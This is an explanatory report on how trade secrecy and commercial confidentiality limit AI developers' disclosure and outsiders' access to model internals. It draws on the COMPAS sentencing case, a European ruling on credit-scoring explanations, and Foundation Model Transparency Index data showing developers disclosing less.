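# Trade Secrecy and Commercial Confidentiality as Limits on AI Disclosure and on Access to Model Internals

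## What is a trade secret, and which parts of an AI model can be one?

A trade secret is business information that has value because its holder keeps it from competitors. The law protects it against theft and breach of confidence for as long as it stays secret. The formula for Coca-Cola is the usual example. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) hold the same kind of information, including the text they trained a model on, their training methods, and the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers.

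Trade secrecy is part of a wider practice, commercial confidentiality, in which a company withholds information for business reasons whether or not a court would call it a trade secret. AI developers cite competitive sensitivity to defend two restrictions. They publish little about how they make their models, which limits documentation (written disclosure such as data summaries and the "system cards" that accompany a new model). They also let outsiders use a model without looking inside it, which limits the study of model internals (the model's numbers and the computations it performs with them). Competitive sensitivity may not justify both restrictions equally well.

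### The legal test

American and European law define a trade secret in almost the same way. Both require that the information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that reasonable measures be taken to keep it secret. The US federal definition is in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016. The European definition is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. Protection had varied widely between member states until then, and *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) describes the Directive's definition as the first they had in common.

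The first element requires that the information not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, as opposed to the general public. Congress made this explicit in 2016, when it replaced "the public" in the American definition with a person who could profit from the information. A training technique that every AI laboratory uses is therefore not a secret, even if nobody outside the laboratories has heard of it.

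A trade secret does not have to be completely secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, explains in its *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* that two firms can hold the same secret if each arrived at it independently, and that a firm can share a secret with a partner under a confidentiality agreement without losing it. A combination of public elements can also qualify if the combination itself is secret, as with a private process for mixing well-known chemicals.

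The second element is value, which must come from the information being secret. A dataset is not a trade secret merely because it is of high quality or was expensive to produce. The value can be potential rather than actual. Knowing which experiments failed can also be valuable, because it saves a competitor from repeating them, and WIPO counts such "negative" information as capable of protection.

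Whether measures are reasonable depends on the circumstances, and WIPO lists the size of the company, the value of the information and the risk of theft among the relevant factors. Passwords, access on a "need to know" basis and non-disclosure agreements will often be enough. A developer that posts its model for anyone to download has plainly not taken reasonable measures to keep that file secret, though it may still hold secrets about how it made the file.

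Even when all three elements are present, the holder has a remedy only against improper conduct, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, and not against a rival who discovers the same thing independently or works it out by studying a product. Studying a product in this way, known as reverse engineering, is lawful in both the United States and the European Union, although the Directive allows contracts to prohibit it. The two systems differ more in theory. Kilic (2024) points out in *Into Uncharted Waters* that American law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, while European law does not recognise them as an exclusive right.

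### Claims that nobody has tested

Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no application, examination or registration. Protection begins as soon as the information meets the legal test. No official list of an AI developer's trade secrets exists, so a company that calls something a trade secret is making a legal claim rather than reporting an official finding.

According to WIPO, the law does not presume that a trade secret claim is valid, and a holder who sues must prove each element. Outsiders can do little to judge the claim because they cannot see the information. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe this difficulty in licensing, where a buyer has to sign a confidentiality agreement before finding out what is for sale. The Directive's rules on court proceedings cover an "alleged trade secret" as well as a proven one, and the duty of confidence ends if a final decision finds that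 the information did not meet the definition.

Julius Hattingh, a legal scholar at Yale, writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that often only a court confirms that information is a trade secret. Until then, he writes, AI firms have an incentive to treat everything that might qualify as a trade secret as if it were one. Kilic likewise finds that trade secret claims have become easier to assert and harder to dispute.

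A developer can usually leave its training data out of a report without relying on any legal right, because it needs one only where a rule requires publication. Trade secret status starts to matter when someone takes the information, or when a statute, regulator or court demands it. The Directive leaves in force any European or national law that requires disclosure in the public interest. The position is more complicated in the United States because trade secrets there have some constitutional protection as property.

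### Four reasons for withholding

Trade secrecy is one of four reasons a developer may have for withholding information. These reasons differ in who is not supposed to get the information, but public statements often conflate them.

Trade secrecy in the strict sense protects a developer's information from competitors. It is not a reason to withhold that information from someone who does not compete with the developer and will not pass it on.

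Contractual confidentiality comes from a promise. A developer may agree to keep the terms private when it licenses a publisher's archive, or an evaluator may sign a non-disclosure agreement before testing a model. The promise can cover information that would fail the legal test for a trade secret. WIPO's *Trade secrets and digital objects* distinguishes trade secrets from "shared data with limited access", which a company passes to selected partners under contract and technical controls, and which need not be secret in the legal sense. A contract binds those who sign it, while trade secret law can also apply to a third party who knew, or should have known, that the information came from a breach.

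Security is meant to prevent theft and misuse of the model. A description of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them, and someone could run a stolen copy without them. These concerns would remain even if the developer had no competitors.

The fourth reason for secrecy is legal exposure, and the people kept out are claimants and regulators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests that some owners may keep datasets private because this helps protect them from copyright claims or complaints about how they handle data. It is doubtful that this alone could make a dataset a trade secret. The Directive's preamble describes commercial value broadly enough to include harm to the holder's "business or financial interests", which a lawsuit would certainly cause. But under the preamble, the holder should also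 have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and the Directive denies a remedy against a person who reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

A developer may have several reasons to withhold the same item. Bucknall and colleagues observe that training datasets are costly to assemble, may contain private or harmful material, and may expose the developer to copyright liability, and that data protection law may prevent their release. A developer that cites "competitive reasons" when asked for its data may have any or all of these in mind.

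### What a developer holds

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations governed by billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The final numbers are called the weights. Further training, called fine-tuning, then makes the model more helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Each stage produces something the developer could keep secret.

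| Item | What it is | Why a rival would want it | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, code, images and human ratings that the model learns from | Good data is costly to collect, and some of it, such as users' posts on a parent company's services, is available to nobody else | Whether it contains copyrighted, private or harmful material, and whether a good test score reflects reasoning or familiar examples |
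| Data mixture | The share of each source in the whole, and the rules for filtering | It would save many trial runs | Which languages, subjects and types of material the developer favoured or removed |
| Methods | The procedures for training and fine-tuning, and for drawing better answers from a finished model | Better methods raise performance without more data or hardware | Why the model behaves as it does, and how the developer trained it for safety |
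| Compute | The amount of processing that went into the model, and the hardware that supplied it | It shows what a given result costs | The scale of the project, and whether rules that depend on a compute threshold apply |
| Architecture | The layout of the network: the type, number and size of its layers | An efficient layout gives the same performance for less compute | Likely causes of odd behaviour, and suitable remedies |
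| Weights | The numbers learned in training, which determine what the model computes | Whoever has the file has the model, without the cost of training it | Whether harmful abilities remain beneath the safety training, and which mechanisms produce a behaviour |
| Activations | The intermediate values that the model computes while it processes one input | They may help a rival to reconstruct the model | What information the model uses on the way to an answer |
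| Chain of thought | The reasoning text that some models write before the final answer | It could serve as training material for a competing model | The steps that led to an answer, so far as the text reflects them |
| Evaluation results | The developer's own measurements of ability, safety and failure | They show which approaches worked and what the developer may release next | How capable and how dangerous the developer has found the model to be |

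Hattingh's list of possible AI trade secrets includes most of the technical items here, as well as system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), research ideas and business strategy. He thinks even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability could qualify, if the company keeps that fact secret and would lose an advantage from its release.

Some parts of a model fit the legal test better than others. Weights fit easily as long as the developer keeps the file secure, because nobody else has it and it is obviously valuable to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models of the time at tens of millions of dollars. Methods and architecture also fit where they go beyond published research. The same paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about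 every eight months, so a lead in algorithms can be valuable while it lasts.

Training data is a harder case. WIPO says that raw data generally does not qualify unless it is unique or difficult to obtain, and that processed data is more likely to qualify. A secret combination of public elements can be a trade secret, so a developer's selection of public web pages might qualify even though the individual pages do not. On that view, the mixture has a stronger claim than most of the documents in it. The activations from a single question have little commercial value, and the developer's interest in protecting activations lies mainly in what a large collection might reveal about the weights.

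One item can therefore reveal another. Bucknall and colleagues note that outsiders can infer details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which gives the developer a reason to hide those probabilities too. Developers thus tend to protect both the information that is valuable in itself and the information that could reveal it.

Outsiders sometimes need much less information than the trade secret contains. For example, an evaluator has to know that the model being tested is the one on sale, because a developer could submit a different version. An exact description of the version might reveal how the developer built it. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let the evaluator confirm this without disclosing anything else. Other needs are harder to meet without revealing the secret. Researchers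 showed that GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. How impressive this is depends on how many similar drawings were in the training data, and only someone with access to the data can check.

### Three kinds of opacity and three kinds of access

Secrecy is only one reason AI systems are hard to understand. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read computer code. The third comes from how machine learning works. A system adjusts very many numbers at once, and the result does not correspond to steps a person would recognise as reasoning. Burrell's examples, a network that reads handwritten digits and a spam filter, were tiny by present standards.

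Documentation and the study of internals address different parts of this problem. A published account of training data and methods reduces deliberate secrecy, and if it is in plain language, it also helps readers without technical training. It does little about the third form, because developers cannot write down what they do not understand. Researchers have to examine the model's weights and activations to address that form, and this work is called interpretability. Deliberate secrecy can obstruct it too, by denying researchers access to the weights and activations.

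How far an outsider can get depends on the type of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the terms that much of the field uses:

- black-box access, in which the outsider sends inputs, sees outputs and gets nothing more;
- white-box access, in which the outsider can inspect the weights and activations or run computations on them; and
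- outside-the-box access, which covers material about the model, such as code, training data, methods and the findings of internal tests.

There are also intermediate levels of access. With "grey-box" access, an outsider sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. This matters because it lets the auditor study a secret without possessing it.

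Any ChatGPT user has black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least this much, partly because it produces evidence of how the system actually behaves without exposing proprietary technology. They accept that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice. But Casper and colleagues consider it inadequate for rigorous audits.

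White-box and outside-the-box access provide different kinds of information. An auditor with a model's complete weights could study its mechanisms but would still have no record of the data behind them. Complete training records would not let the auditor examine the model's activations. Most of the items in the table clearly fall under one kind of access. The chain of thought is an exception because it is ordinary text that anyone could read without special tools, but the developer decides whether the user sees it.

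## How did secrecy first limit explanations of automated decisions?

Courts dealt with secret algorithms well before large language models. In the 2010s, officials and companies used scoring programs to help decide who got bail, parole or credit. Some of the people scored asked how the programs had reached their results, and the companies that made the programs replied that the method was a trade secret.

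### State v. Loomis

In 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, a state corrections officer wrote a report on him and attached a risk assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by the company Northpointe.

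COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to estimate how likely people with a similar history are to reoffend. It scores three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

Loomis appealed. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he could see his scores and the answers recorded for him on 21 questions, such as how often the police had arrested him, but not how much weight each answer carried or how the program turned the answers into a score. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also said that COMPAS treated gender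 as a cause of crime, while the state said that the program only compared men with other men. Because the method was secret, the court could not establish which side was right.

Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Courts had previously ruled against judges who relied on a report the defendant was not allowed to read. The court rejected the comparison with those cases in a 7–0 decision with two concurring opinions, summarised in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge and could check the answers and argue that the scores were wrong. The judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court noted that Northpointe considers COMPAS a trade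 secret but did not examine whether it meets the legal definition.

The court did set conditions for using COMPAS at sentencing:

- A judge may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- The scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
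- Any report that contains a COMPAS assessment must carry written warnings. One is that the program's proprietary nature has kept its weights and calculations secret. Others are that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

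Judges learned from the warning about secrecy that information was missing, but the warning gave them none of it, so they had little basis for deciding how much to discount a score. One concurring justice called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked at the hearing how the program worked, and neither side could tell them much. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason.

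Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. According to the law blog Written Description (2017), the Court asked for the views of the solicitor general, who represents the federal government, before declining to hear it.

### Should criminal courts protect trade secrets?

Loomis's case was about due process. In other criminal cases, defendants have asked for the source code of the software that produced evidence against them, and developers have claimed a privilege, a right to withhold information from a court. The ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* reports that courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington refused such requests. The stakes can be higher than in a dispute over sentencing, because the evidence can help decide whether a defendant is guilty. A court convicted Billy Ray Johnson largely on DNA analysis by a program whose source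 code nobody outside the company that made it had examined.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that trade secrets should not be privileged in criminal cases at all. She regards the privilege as historically unfounded, harmful to defendants and unnecessary to protect developers, since a judge can give the information to the defence and forbid them to pass it on. She also argues that the privilege protects developers more than trade secret law does, because it keeps information even from a defendant who has done nothing improper to get it and does not compete with the developer.

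One argument for the trade secret privilege is consistency, since courts generally apply the same rules of evidence to civil and criminal cases. Wexler replies that parties have very different rights to obtain information before trial in the two kinds of case, so the same rule can produce different results.

Developers say that disclosure could cost them revenue or let others steal their work. The risk is real, because an expert for the defence might also work for a competitor, and a court order cannot make leaked code secret again. Developers could also argue that companies would not build such tools without secrecy, but Natalie Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* concludes that secrecy is unnecessary for producing well-designed tools.

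A better argument for the developers is that others can test a program's accuracy without seeing its formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a New York study that found COMPAS satisfactory. In California, a 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's offenders. A 2010 study there found it reliable, although its scale for violent reoffending missed the conventional standard. Such studies can measure how often the scores are right across a population, but a defendant can't learn from them why his own score is high or whether a mistake in his file changed it.

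### Opaque only because it is proprietary

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes two kinds of black box. Some models are too complicated for any human to understand, and others are closed because they are proprietary. She puts COMPAS in the proprietary group. Experts designed it from surveys rather than by machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published the model.

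Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model called CORELS, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This weakens the case for secrecy, because a court could have had similar accuracy from a method that anyone can read. But it is hard to charge for three rules, and Rudin points out that competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, so its owner has an incentive to make it more complicated.

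Researchers who cannot see a model often build a second one that imitates its results, and offer that as an explanation. Rudin objects that an imitation can reach similar results in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica built a model of COMPAS that used race, and accused the original of depending on race. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica also found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding too, but the finding does not depend on the imitation, because it compares COMPAS's scores with what defendants went on to do.

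Because of a legal obstacle, researchers studying COMPAS used technical methods to guess at information that Northpointe already had and could have disclosed.

Disclosing the formula would have helped defendants and judges. If data entry has a 1% error rate per factor, about 73% of assessments with 130 factors will contain at least one error. Without the formula, a defendant cannot tell which errors matter. Rudin also reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges do not know this.

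Even the role of criminal history is in dispute. Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that the scores were based largely on it, but Rudin writes that they do not seem to depend on it heavily. In Loomis, the judge used the scores to support a conclusion drawn partly from Loomis's record, so if the scores mostly reflected that record, the judge was counting it twice.

Rudin also answers the argument that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. She argues that if a score measures the right thing, trying to improve it should do some good. For example, a person who raises their credit score should have become more creditworthy. On this view, a score that people can raise without any real improvement is badly designed.

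### How far this applies to neural networks

A commercial language model is usually a black box in both senses, because it is secret and hard to interpret. Ending the secrecy would not by itself produce an explanation. The expert in Loomis's case could have recalculated his scores from COMPAS's formula, but an expert given a neural network's weights would have billions of numbers that even the developer cannot interpret, which is the third of Burrell's forms of opacity.

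Rudin's remedy is also harder to apply to language models, because no short list of rules can do everything they do. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. In her experience, such models usually exist for structured data, such as ages and numbers of arrests, but she accepts that deep learning has major advantages in fields such as computer vision. However, her proposal would still be relevant if a bank used a language model to score loan applications, because a much simpler model might do that job just as well.

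Secrecy still makes a neural network harder to understand. Rudin notes that if a complicated model is public, outsiders at least know its form and variables and can try to analyse its parts.

Some of the questions Loomis's expert raised could be answered without understanding the calculation. He asked which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, and the court noted that nobody had validated the program for Wisconsin. The developer of a neural network can answer similar questions about its training data and tests even if it cannot explain any of the network's outputs, so complexity is a poor reason for withholding that kind of documentation.

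### A credit refusal in Austria

European law approached the problem through data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect them. In most cases they can also contest the decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what this information must include.

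A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

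CK won in 2019, but the company gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court. The court noticed that the information the company had given her showed her credit standing as very good, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. The court's expert thought that she needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of other scores to check hers against. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

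The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show her which of her data the company used. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is easy to understand. The company also cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its calculations are complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

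This interpretation reduces the conflict with secrecy, since a useful explanation may not need to include the formula. Rudin is more sceptical of explanations that describe what would have changed the result. A lender might tell an applicant to reduce her debt when increasing her income would be easier for her, and the lender is unlikely to know which is easier.

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court needs the information itself because it cannot judge from the company's description alone whether a restriction is proportionate. The GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, so handing over the information does not make it public. Austrian law had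 ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

Loomis had no equivalent procedure. Northpointe withheld its method from both the judge and the defendant, and no independent body decided whether it was entitled to. The European approach is an early form of confidential review by approved outsiders, although the outsider is a public authority resolving one person's complaint.

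### How Austria has applied the ruling

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers less than two weeks later. It said it would apply the ruling immediately and that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, because the explanation has to address the individual's own case. Companies that claim a trade secret may have to give the authority the information, and those that fail to explain or to cooperate can be fined.

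Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. In June 2026 it overturned a ruling in favour of a man who had asked a credit-scoring company for an explanation. A mail-order retailer had looked up his score in 2019, and the lower court had reasoned that a score like his could influence a retailer's decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the right applies only where an actual automated decision has had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and that the lower court had not established that there was one.

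The judgment does not discuss trade secrets, but it affects how often anyone will have to weigh them. A person who knows only that a retailer looked up their score may struggle to show that a decision followed. Researchers and journalists who want to know how a scoring system works can use this right only if the system has been used to make a decision about them.

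## What do frontier developers withhold, and has disclosure declined?

The Austrian cases concern what a company must tell one person about one decision. The public has mostly had to rely on what developers chose to publish about how they built their language models. OpenAI published a lot about this in 2020 but was publishing very little by 2023.

### From GPT-3 to o3

OpenAI described GPT-3, then one of the largest language models any developer had disclosed, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper covers the models, the training data and the training process. One table lists eight versions, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that become the weights) in 96 layers, and gives training settings such as how much text the computer processed before each adjustment. OpenAI trained every version on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of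 words. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that the text took up 570 gigabytes, compared with 40 for the previous model, GPT-2.

Readers could also work out the training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has a table of the parameters, training tokens and compute of GPT-3 and several models from other developers. For the largest version of GPT-3, the compute is about six times the product of its parameters and training tokens, or roughly 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The same rule fits two other models in the table, Gopher and Chinchilla. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can estimate the third. Google later used a version of this point to justify withholding its own figures.

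The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) focuses on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety, and only outlines how OpenAI made it. GPT-4 is a "Transformer-style" model, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using publicly available and licensed data, and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method.

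OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, without saying which reason applied to which item. GPT-4's size would be useful to a rival planning its own model. It is less clear how it would help someone misuse GPT-4, which requires access to the model rather than a description of it. The safety argument is stronger if the fear is that other companies would use published methods to build equally powerful models with less care, but then both reasons support keeping the information from competitors.

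OpenAI also said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's disclosures about o3, its flagship model by 2025. The table compares these disclosures with those for the two earlier models.

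| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | o3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, with the dimensions of each layer | The general type of architecture, but no size | No complete account of basic properties such as size and architecture |
| Training data | 300 billion tokens, and a section on the data | Public and licensed data, with nothing on how OpenAI assembled it | Neither the amount nor the mix of languages and subjects, and very little on where the data came from |
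| Training compute | About 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training method | A section on the process, with settings for each version | Next-token prediction, then human feedback | No training code and no figure for how long training took |

OpenAI did not name the company that supplied the computing for o3, although it had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier a year earlier.

OpenAI disclosed much more about safety. Four of 13 companies, including OpenAI, tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Three, including OpenAI, published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. OpenAI's documentation had shifted from how the company made a model to how the model behaves, so readers could learn a good deal about o3's risks but not its size.

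Google's disclosure declined in a similar way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists the size and training compute of PaLM, a 2022 Google model. When Wan and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 in 2025, Google earned no points for information about the model itself.

### How the index works

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure and compare how much AI developers disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that can support many products, such as the one behind ChatGPT. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers also wanted to encourage developers to disclose more.

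The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. An indicator asks about a particular piece of information, such as whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run. In the 2025 edition, the indicators fall into three groups:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including data, compute, methods and cost.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
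- 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, what effects it has and what the developer's policies are.

All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for publishing its training compute.

Two researchers score each indicator independently and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The company then receives its draft scores and can correct them or disclose more. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average at this stage.

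The researchers have collected the information in three different ways:

| Edition | Companies scored | Who supplied the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

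For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), researchers asked 19 companies to write a report addressing every indicator, and 14 did so. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed, a fall in participation from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the researchers did not score them.

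The researchers also scored six companies that had not sent a report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. They searched company websites, technical papers and filings with regulators, with help from an AI agent. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, and for an average of eight it missed material that they had found. A company may therefore have lost some points because information it had published was hard to find.

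Some of the researchers and their institutions have ties to the companies being scored. One of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. The two Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM scored highest in 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say the partnerships did not affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports for all 13 companies, so outsiders can check the scores.

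### What companies disclose least

Companies disclose least about how they build their models. In 2025 the average company earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, 13.8 of the 30 model points and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points. The image-generator company Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned no upstream points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the points on average. Eight of the 13 disclosed neither the size of their dataset nor its mix of languages or subjects. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals.

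None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests used to measure their models' abilities. A model may do well on a test only because it has seen the problems before, so readers lack the information they need to judge the test results that 12 of the companies published.

Companies earned 26% of the points for compute. Nine named the provider of their computing, which is easy for a company that owns the hardware. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run used. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues compared the scores with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind major models, and found that companies were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute,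 which leaves the public to rely on outside estimates for those models.

The companies that disclose their compute also have smaller projects. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and Writer estimates that its own cost $7–8 million.

Scores were also low for data on how people use the models (25%) and for the models' impact (29%). Ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy and water used in training or the carbon it emitted. Every company did publish its terms of use and a list of changes to its model.

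Total scores ranged from 14 to 95. IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Seven companies scored between 26 and 46, including Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. The four (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30 and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they want to know about its data and testing. Disclosure is therefore a way for such companies to win customers, and IBM advertises Granite partly on its transparency.

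However, the gap depends heavily on three companies. Amazon scored lower than Anthropic and Google, which sell to both groups. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers.

### Has disclosure declined?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40, but notes that the criteria had changed. The companies scored were also different, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

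About two thirds of the 17-point drop came from changes in which companies were scored. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left after 2024 had averaged more than 60.

Of the nine developers, IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while the other seven scores all fell, by about 14 points on average.

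Six companies have been in all three editions. They averaged about 36 in 2023, 53 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. All six rose in 2024 and all six fell in 2025, but four ended higher than they began:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

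Even this comparison has problems, because the researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Many were stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

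The rise in 2024 is also partly due to the method. When the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this information was valuable, such as the amount of compute, but in other cases companies merely clarified that they did not use human workers to create training data.

The change in method may have affected Mistral most. Its score fell from 55 to 18, and it lost all of its upstream points. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but the researchers wrote the 2025 one, and the reports they wrote scored about half as much on average as those written by companies. Mistral's flagship had also changed, from a model anyone could download to one that Mistral kept closed. The fall therefore reflects both a real change in Mistral's policy and less complete information.

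Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of decline because Meta wrote its own report in both years. It published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. In its Llama 2 report, Meta listed the kinds of harmful content it considered, such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice, but it published no similar list for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who created training data.

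The nine unchanged indicators allow the cleanest comparison. Wan and colleagues found several cases where a company answered a question in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its dataset, which it had given as 1.2 trillion tokens. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider.

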